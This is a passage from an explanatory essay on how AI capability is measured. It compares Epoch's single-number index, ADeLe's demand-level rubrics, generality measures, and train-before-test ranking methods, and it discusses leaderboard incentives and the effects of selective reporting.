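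The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether they can work out where a picture was taken, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The discrepancies are larger in the early index data, where Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both had an index of about 114 but scored 54% and 84% on GSM8K.

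Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. If the best available model has a capability of 2.65 and scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty could be about 3.9 with a slope of 3, or about 5.2 with a slope of 1.5. Scores from the middle of the curve would settle the slope, but no model scores that high yet. Once predicted scores are close to zero, raising the difficulty further barely changes them, so the observed scores do little to limit how high the estimate can go. Ho and colleagues think their figures for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. A forecast of when models will master such a benchmark would then be too pessimistic.

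### Whether one number is enough

Critics can point to the coding and image results as evidence that models' different strengths are lost in a single number. Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they put their six benchmarks on one scale than when they used a separate scale for each.

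The differences matter to people choosing between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so a software company choosing by the overall index would pick the weaker model for its purpose. Even high scores on every benchmark wouldn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

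Ho and colleagues accept that capability has more than one dimension. They chose a single number for simplicity and argue that it predicts most scores well. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity partly address this limitation, but a model gets an index score in a field only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks.

In late August 2026, researchers rebuilt the index with four capabilities per model instead of one. They also added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark's score depends on a weighted combination of the four capabilities, so a strong capability can make up for a weak one. The four axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of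 the fit much better than a single number did. It also placed the best models ahead of every human group on the science axis but behind human experts on abstract puzzles, which a single ranking couldn't express.

The extra detail required extra assumptions, because the table of results was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of axes. To get a consistent answer, the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and added a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the last. The second assumption is awkward for a scale used to measure improvement, although the data can override it. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different positions on long practical tasks. Nobody had given the latest models the tests that best define the older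 question-answering axis, so their positions on it came mostly from the assumptions.

### What a unit of capability means

Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, and Epoch AI calls absolute values of the index "meaningless by themselves". But the formula does give the unit a meaning, because each additional unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^α. On the invented benchmark, GPT-4's odds are about 0.30 and GPT-5's are about 7.0, roughly 23 times higher. A rise from 100 to 110 on the index equals a rise from 140 to 150 in the sense that both multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor.

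That meaning depends on the S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.86 for the S-curve. Under the straight line, equal steps in capability would add equal numbers of percentage points instead of multiplying the odds. Because the two fits are so close, the even spacing of the scale is partly a convention.

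People can translate the units into more familiar terms. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them. Epoch can also convert an index value into expected scores on individual benchmarks. Capability tracks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. These translations work best within the range people already know. If a future model were two GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps ahead of today's best, people couldn't infer from the number alone which tasks it could do.

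### Whether the scale depends on who took the tests

Epoch fits all the data together, so a model's index can change slightly when new results for other models arrive. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

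They ran several checks on this dependence. After dropping benchmarks at random 100 times, they found a median gain of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the zero point made little difference to the estimates. They also compared benchmarks on which AI companies had published results with benchmarks the companies had ignored, because developers might train models to do well on the ones they publish. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. However, Epoch cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

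The checks give good grounds for trusting the overall trend but weaker grounds for trusting any one model's position. They can't show what would happen if the collection included kinds of task that nobody has tested. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let readers choose their own benchmarks. That would make it easier to see how much the scale depends on the selection, but it would produce several scales instead of one.

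Including people among the test-takers shows how much the order of difficulty depends on who takes the tests, as it does in NIST's estimates for GPQA-Diamond. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The one-number index published with the four-axis version had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. If enough future models had strengths closer to those of people, the positions of older models could change too.

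## The view that scales should be fixed by what tasks demand

Some researchers want to determine a question's difficulty from the question itself. Evaluators could then measure one system's ability without results from any other, just as a gym can use known weights to measure one person's strength without testing anyone else. New models would never shift the scale. If this worked, it would make evaluation more independent of the model than any other view proposes, because the scale would be independent as well as the questions and the marking.

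The main attempt is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*; preprint March 2025). They object that item response theory and similar methods are "populational", meaning the results depend on which models are in the sample. For example, two groups used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, on samples of language models collected only months apart. One group found three abilities and the other found one.

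### How a question gets its levels

The method starts with 18 written rubrics, each covering one kind of demand a question can make. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. The Sally–Anne task, the classic version of the question about Hannah, Noah and the sweater, might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows if all A are B and no C are D might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding minds.

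Zhou and colleagues define levels by how rare success is among people, so that level 3 means the same thing on every rubric. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. More formally, a question's level is the smallest number *l* for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who answers correctly. (The paper has "highest" instead of "smallest", but larger groups are always more likely to include such a person, so this must be a slip.) If one person in 100 can answer a question, a group of 100 includes such a person only 63% of the time, but a group of 1,000 almost always does, so the question is level 3.

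GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 levels. To check these levels, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900, with three people per question, and met to settle cases where they were two or more levels apart. The team measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. Values above 0.7 usually count as good. The people averaged 0.83 with each other, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus. These results are encouraging, although the authors probably understand the rubrics better than outsiders would.

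The levels show what a benchmark measures even before a model takes it. Zhou and colleagues propose that a benchmark for an ability should include a wide range of demands on that ability (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and low demands on everything else (averages below 2). None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that met the first condition was attention, the ability to find the relevant details in the text.

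### From one model's answers to its abilities

To measure a new model, evaluators run it on all 16,108 questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. To calculate the success rate for natural science at level 3, for example, they use only questions where the science demand is 3 and no other demand is higher, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They then fit an S-shaped curve for each demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so an ability of 4 means the model gets about half of level 4 questions right, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones.

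Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answered 62% of 3,785 natural-science questions correctly, and its ability, estimated from its curve, was 4.3. If an evaluator made the test harder by adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

Evaluators can then compare a model's abilities with a question's demands, which an average score doesn't let them do. The preprint by Zhou and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a system with four abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The first, third and fourth abilities exceed the demands, but the second is two levels short. Evaluators would therefore predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too weak. They could also ask what would happen if that ability rose to 5, or if a simpler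 version of the question lowered the demand to 1.

The same comparison helps with arguments about whether language models can reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model from early 2025, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of a mathematics benchmark called OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. People describe all of these as tests of reasoning, so the scores could support either side. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2, 1 and 0, while the hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH questions but much more scientific knowledge. The ability profile shows how much reasoning the model can do, which is more useful than knowing only whether it can reason.

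### Familiar questions, long questions and lucky guesses

Some questions are easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is supposed to measure. Zhou and colleagues record three such reasons as separate dimensions.

Atypicality describes how unusual a question is. A model may remember the answer to a common question, so this rating is meant to separate low difficulty from contamination. GPT-4o scored 98.3% on SAT questions, for example, and the authors connect such saturated scores with low atypicality. However, the rating is only a judgement about how familiar a question looks, because nobody searches the training data. An original-looking question that had leaked into it would still be rated highly atypical.

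Volume describes how much work a question contains. Suppose a model gets simple additions right 95% of the time. If an examiner puts ten of them in one question and requires every answer to be correct, the model's chance of success falls to about 60% (0.95¹⁰), even though the arithmetic is no harder. Without a rating for volume, an evaluator might conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic.

Unguessability measures how little a question's format helps a model guess the answer. It runs from 0, where the question gives the answer away, to 100 for a good open-ended question. Multiple-choice questions fall in between because a model can guess. Unguessability is a nineteenth dimension, separate from the 18 demands, because it describes the question's format and doesn't correspond to any ability.

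### Predicting success on new questions

To test whether the levels mean anything, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used a question's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. The table gives the area under the curve, which Su and colleagues also used for hallucination detectors. It measures how well the predictor separates a model's successes from its failures (guessing gives 0.5). The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The rows below the first come from the paper's supplement, where they tried simpler sets of ratings.

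| Information given to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The main baseline was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict success from a question's full text. It did about as well as the 19 ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. A simpler baseline using numerical summaries of the words in each question fell to 0.74. Both lost much more accuracy on new benchmarks than the 19 ratings. Predictions from the ratings also had realistic probabilities, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Once the annotations existed, the random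 forest took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the Llama baseline took roughly 300 GPU hours.

In the third row, familiarity, length and format alone predict a good deal of a model's success, which is a problem for existing benchmarks. For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating alone gives 0.70, and replacing it with the full set of ratings adds only 0.05, so the rubrics predict slightly better. Their bigger advantage is that they can explain a failure, which a general difficulty rating can't.

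Prediction was also weaker for some of the strongest models. When DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings, the predictor reached 0.80 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks but only 0.67 for OpenAI's o1. The authors attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. They expect a better spread of questions to make prediction nearly as good on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but they haven't yet shown this.

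### What the profiles of 15 models showed

Six of the 15 models came from OpenAI, five were Llama models from Meta, and four were small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Their overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

Knowledge depended mainly on model size and was greater in larger models. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had higher abilities in logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding people's minds, and even a model with 7 billion parameters showed the improvement. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale. Average scores can hide this kind of slowdown or falsely suggest one, because they flatten near 100% whether or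 not abilities do.

Newer models have replaced all 15, so the profiles now mainly demonstrate the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the rubric-based approach from abilities to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. An ADeLe author had called this an especially exciting next step for safety research in the forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, while acknowledging a likely bias in the method's favour.

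Profiling a current model with the 2024 questions would probably reveal less than profiling the original 15 models did. The best of those models still had a success rate well above zero at level 5, and some of their estimated abilities were above 5, where there were no questions. A newer model that answered nearly everything correctly would be above the measured part of the scale.

### How far the independence goes

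Once the questions have their levels, a model's abilities depend only on its own answers, so removing the other 14 models from the study would not change its profile. This is an advantage over the Epoch index, where new results for one model can slightly move another. But Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the levels and abilities are completely independent of other tasks and systems, which is harder to defend.

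The most obvious difficulty is that a language model assigns the levels. If GPT-4o misjudges what a question requires, the mistake goes into the scale. Human raters put one question about fertilization at level 0 for applied-science knowledge, while GPT-4o put it at level 4. The paper argues that the choice of annotator makes little difference as long as the model is good enough. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83 against 0.86), and its ratings predicted success about equally well. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse on both counts. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models even when DeepSeek-V3 set the levels, so its predictability probably doesn't come from having set them itself.

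This is good evidence that the scale isn't specific to GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that the levels are correct, because different language models can make the same mistakes. The choice of questions also depended partly on models. The researchers rejected benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored above 75%, used GPT-4o to find faulty questions, and dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two language models disagreed about how to mark GPT-4o's answers.

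Another objection is that the scales are built around people. The list of abilities comes partly from human psychology and may omit a skill that matters for machines. Zhou and colleagues answer that they also drew on research into animals and AI, and didn't assume that abilities correlate in machines as they do in humans. They kept some dimensions that barely distinguish today's models because these may matter later. For example, rubrics for reasoning would have revealed little about most models before 2024 but became informative once reasoning models arrived.

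That reply addresses the list of abilities but not the levels, which depend on how many people can answer. Something that only one person in 1,000 knows may be easy for a model trained on most of the internet. The rule of thumb is also only a guess about the human population. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to replace it with estimates. The researchers start from questions with known human results, use a language model to adjust for differences in education, age, health and language between the people tested and the world population, and convert the estimated success rates into levels. This would give the scale a firmer basis, though it would still measure difficulty for humans.

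The claim that the levels form a ratio scale also has a mathematical problem. On such a scale, level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, and Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. The S-curves they fit don't behave this way. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1 and 2 at level 2, whereas halving would give 1.5. The order of the levels may still be sound, but claims that one level is twice as demanding as another need better support.

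The scale has no upper limit, which makes the ability of strong models hard to measure. The researchers add an imaginary point with zero success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight, so that every curve eventually comes down. If a model answered everything correctly up to level 5, the data couldn't show where its ability lay between 5 and 20. The researchers plan to add harder levels, and argue that this won't disturb older results because older models would fail the new questions anyway. That is reasonable for a model with an ability of 3. It's less convincing for a model whose ability is already extrapolated beyond 5, since the new questions would replace the extrapolation with real results. The new questions will also be hard to write. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a million could answer a question at level 7, and the human raters already found some of the existing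 questions beyond their expertise.

The example with four abilities also assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues test a formula that uses the logistic function to convert each gap between ability and demand into a probability, then averages the probabilities. The gaps in the example are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which become 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the question requires all four abilities, the weakest one limits the chance of success to about 12%, and the system will probably fail. If strengths can fully compensate for weaknesses, an ordinary average gives 67%, and the system will probably succeed.

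Of the averages the researchers tried on real models, the one that best separated successes from failures gives low values extra weight without letting them dominate. In the four-ability example, leaving out unguessability, it gives about 57%, so it doesn't predict the failure that the example is meant to illustrate. The example is a simplification, though, since a real question has 18 demands. The researchers' main answer is that the random forest doesn't need to assume how the demands combine, because it learns this from a model's results. This works, but the prediction then requires a trained predictor, and a reader can no longer get it by simply comparing two profiles.

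Finally, a model's measured abilities depend somewhat on which questions are in the test. If most level 4 science questions also demand level 4 reasoning, a model with good scientific knowledge but poor reasoning will fail many of them and get a low science score. The same model would score higher on a test with purer questions, which demand little besides scientific knowledge. The supplement acknowledges this dependence, and the *Nature* paper calls for benchmarks with purer questions. Until those exist, a model's profile will depend on the choice of benchmarks, though not on other models.

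### Choosing questions without past results

Demand levels can also help evaluators estimate a model's score from a small number of questions. The adaptive tests of Hofmann and colleagues have the same aim, but they first needed results from 102 other models. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions by what they demand, so evaluators can use the method on a new benchmark that no model has taken.

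GPT-4o rates each question on 16 of the ADeLe scales. Software then groups questions with similar demands and picks one from each group. The model being tested answers only these questions, and weighting each answer by the size of its group gives a first estimate of the model's score. Curves fitted to the model's results on each scale predict its answers to the other questions, which gives a second estimate. The final score is a weighted average of the two.

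*Scales++* estimated full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points from 0.25% of the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, the error was 2.9 points from 2% of the questions. A rival method based on item response theory needs the results of 319 earlier models. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions, it needs 3.19 million model answers before the first new test, compared with 160,000 ratings for *Scales++*. Bean and colleagues also trained a small network that predicted the ratings for the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

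These results offer practical support for the idea behind ADeLe. If demand levels were mostly noise, they couldn't replace the results of hundreds of models with so little loss of accuracy. Using them also doesn't require assuming that future models will fail on the same questions as past ones. But estimating a benchmark score is easier than measuring an ability, because errors in the levels of individual questions can cancel out.

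### Measuring generality instead of abilities

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that evaluators need to look for hidden abilities. They mainly criticize the use of benchmarks such as ARC-AGI to measure intelligence. They point out that the models that score best on ARC-AGI aren't always the ones people prefer on LMArena, where users vote between answers. In their view, such benchmarks rest on three assumptions: that a system should do well on many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that a real inner property explains success (realism). They think evaluation needs only generality.

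They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a mix of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how common each task is. To illustrate, they imagine three engineers designing robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three sports, one trains only for the first two, and one tries to build a general "athletic intelligence". The first engineer succeeds, the second engineer's robot can't play polo, and the third finds that no single inner property fits such different sports. However, the authors simply stipulate these outcomes, so the story explains their position without giving much reason to accept it. ADeLe's predictions are some evidence on the other side, since estimates of hidden abilities did help to forecast success on new tasks.

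Generality has the advantage that evaluators can update the mix of tasks as people's uses of AI change, but doing so also changes the score. Suppose one robot scores 0.8 on two of the three sports and 0.1 on polo, while another scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the second robot leads by 0.60 to 0.57. If people stop playing polo and evaluators drop it, the first leads by 0.80 to 0.60, although neither robot has changed.

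Dhar and colleagues agree that an average isn't enough, because a model that fails only on easy tasks and one that fails only on hard tasks can have the same average. They therefore add a measure called generality, based on a curve of success against difficulty much like ADeLe's. Generality is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along the difficulty axis, so a model that solves all the easy tasks and fails all the harder ones has a small spread and high generality.

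On its own, this formula favours weak models. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and another solves every task up to difficulty 4, their generality scores are about 1.22 and 0.43, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar ability, so evaluators have to measure ability too. It also requires a difficulty rating for every task. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, but they would still need a way to rate thousands of different tasks without relying on the models under test, which is the problem Zhou and colleagues were trying to solve.

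## The view that rankings carry over if models are equally prepared

An evaluator who only wants to know which of several models is best needs their order, not a difficulty rating for every task. That order may also last longer than the models' scores. Moritz Hardt and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argue that it can carry over from one benchmark to another if every model has had the same preparation. Older image benchmarks largely met this condition because they came with their own training images. Most language-model benchmarks don't include training data, so the group proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it.

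### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers competed to classify in the 2010s. They used the same test images for almost a decade, so their models might have become fitted to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched the same website for photographs from a similar period and gave workers the original labelling instructions. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

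Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place. The top model slipped to third and the fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them. A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

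new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%, so the better model loses less. This is evidence against the suspicion that reuse had spoiled the benchmark. If it had, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had more chances to tune them to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could reproduce the original accuracies almost exactly by picking the easiest images they had collected.

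For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on the new dataset from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as they had on ImageNet.

### Why an order is safer than a score

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) examine what would justify the claim that progress on ImageNet is progress in classifying images. The claim requires generalizing from the test images to similar images, then to other image benchmarks, and finally to the task in general. Absolute scores don't carry over to other benchmarks, because accuracy drops sharply even when the images change only a little. Rankings mostly do, since models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on those benchmarks.

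A score carries over only if the new test is as hard as the old one, but a ranking can survive a harder test as long as the extra difficulty affects the models by similar amounts. However, a ranking omits how far apart the models are. When researchers marked ImageNet answers against expert labels that allowed several correct answers per image, the gaps between models shrank, which a ranking alone wouldn't show. Hardt accepts this loss of detail in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

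### How unequal preparation distorts the order

Developers of language models choose their own training data, and many benchmarks supply only test questions. A developer who knows a popular benchmark uses multiple-choice questions can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. This is called training on the test task, and unlike contamination, it doesn't involve the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but they show that it can make one model look better than another merely because the first was trained more on the task.

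They tested 56 base models, meaning models that haven't had separate training to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about that time begin to mention training practices that resemble the tests. Newer models often use more computation, so the researchers adjusted for it with the formula

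accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from this extra training, as we would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

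To check this explanation, the team tried to recreate the advantage by giving some of the older models practice and comparing them with the same models without it. The practised versions led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead. When both groups then received the full practice, the gap between them almost disappeared.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. In the usual version of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the software doesn't list the options, but checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut their lead from about 7 points to 1. Memorised test items can't easily explain a lead that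 appears when old questions get a new format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining much knowledge.

Practice also changed which developer seemed to be ahead. At the same level of computation, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older research family. After equal practice, none of the three was better than the others, so much of the apparent gain in efficiency came from preparation. Newer models may still have improved overall, because these comparisons hold computation constant.

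Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at high altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task, so they would rather give every model that practice.

### Training every model before the test

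In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this correction into a general procedure. The evaluator takes a benchmark with training and test questions and sets some questions aside for validation. Each model goes through the training questions five times at each of three learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model). The evaluator then tests the version of each model that does best on the validation questions, and ranks the models by their test scores. These scores show how good each model can become at the task with the same help, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential.

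They applied the procedure to 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. To reduce the computation needed, they trained a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model.

To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Four models make six pairs, and the benchmarks disagree only about A and B. With five agreements and one disagreement,

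τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| | Tested as released | Trained before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean τ, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mean τ, language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Mean τ, mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Mean τ, NQ-Open against all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation explained by one factor | 70% | 86% |

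If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks order 24% of the pairs of models differently, and a τ of 0.76 means 12%. Equal practice therefore halved the disagreement, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The second and third rows show that even two mathematics tests can disagree without equal practice, so a company that chose a model by its score on one could easily have chosen differently by the other.

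The last row comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores, or factor, that captures the most variation between models. Earlier studies had found that a few such factors explain most public benchmark scores. After equal practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation, and 93% among the Qwen models alone. This factor rose with training computation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other factors may partly reflect differences in practice. If so, some of the specialised strengths visible in ordinary scores would not be lasting differences between models.

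Fine-tuning could have created the agreement, for example by favoring models that respond well to this method of training. To check this, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text, before any fine-tuning. They used text from 2025 that the models couldn't have seen. For base models, perplexity predicted the rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78. The rankings therefore seem to reflect something the models had before fine-tuning.

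The figure of 0.76 should still be treated with care. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any reasonable test should rank the largest above the smallest. This can't explain the improvement, since the same models were used in both comparisons, but agreement about the few best models could be lower than the average. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with practice. Most of those models were very small, so the decision is understandable, but it excludes cases in which the method had trouble.

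### What equal preparation does to incentives

A correction for unequal practice would be less useful if developers responded by giving their models even more practice. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game. The leaderboard's designer first decides how much practice to give every model. The developers then simultaneously decide how much more to add. Each developer pays for the practice it adds and receives a reward that depends on rank. The game has a Nash equilibrium if, for some set of choices, no developer can gain by changing only its own.

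Suppose first place is worth $10 million and second place $4 million, and the developer in second place can overtake the leader by spending $1 million on practice. That would be profitable, so there is no equilibrium in which nobody practises. There is no equilibrium in which someone practises either. Chen and colleagues prove that the weaker model can't finish ahead of the stronger one in an equilibrium. The weaker model's developer would therefore be paying for practice that doesn't improve its rank, so it would stop. The leader could then stop too, and overtaking would be cheap again. The same reasoning works for any number of developers, starting with the one in last place.

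The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody adds any practice, and it exists only if

cost of overtaking the next model ≥ reward for overtaking it

at every rank. Chen and colleagues say that current benchmarks produce games with no equilibrium, but the theorem is conditional. It applies to a leaderboard where at least one developer could profitably overtake the next, which is most likely when scores are close together. (The theorem also covers only equilibria in which developers choose a definite amount of practice instead of randomising.)

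Equal practice makes it harder for one model to overtake another because practice has diminishing returns. Once every model has learned most of what the practice material can teach, a developer has to add much more practice to gain another point. With enough equal practice, the inequality holds at every rank, so no developer has a reason to add more, and the models rank in order of quality.

Chen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with Qwen2.5 models on WinoGrande. Without equal practice, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing it would take another 384,668. The second number is extrapolated from fitted curves, so its exact value isn't reliable, but the increase is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were substantially wrong.

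The proof's assumptions are more doubtful than its arithmetic. It assumes that a better model scores higher whenever two models have had equal practice, which is close to what the evaluator hopes to establish. It also assumes that developers know the quality of each other's models and that luck doesn't affect scores, though on real leaderboards it affects them a lot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) discusses the 27 private versions of Llama 4 that were tried before launch on Chatbot Arena, the user-voting site later renamed LMArena. Only the best result was published. Choosing the best of 27 can add about 45 points to a model's rating through variation in the votes alone, enough to swap the ranks of neighbouring models. Equal practice wouldn't prevent this, but a rule against withdrawing bad results, which the AI company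 Cohere recommends, would help.

### Potential is different from behaviour as released

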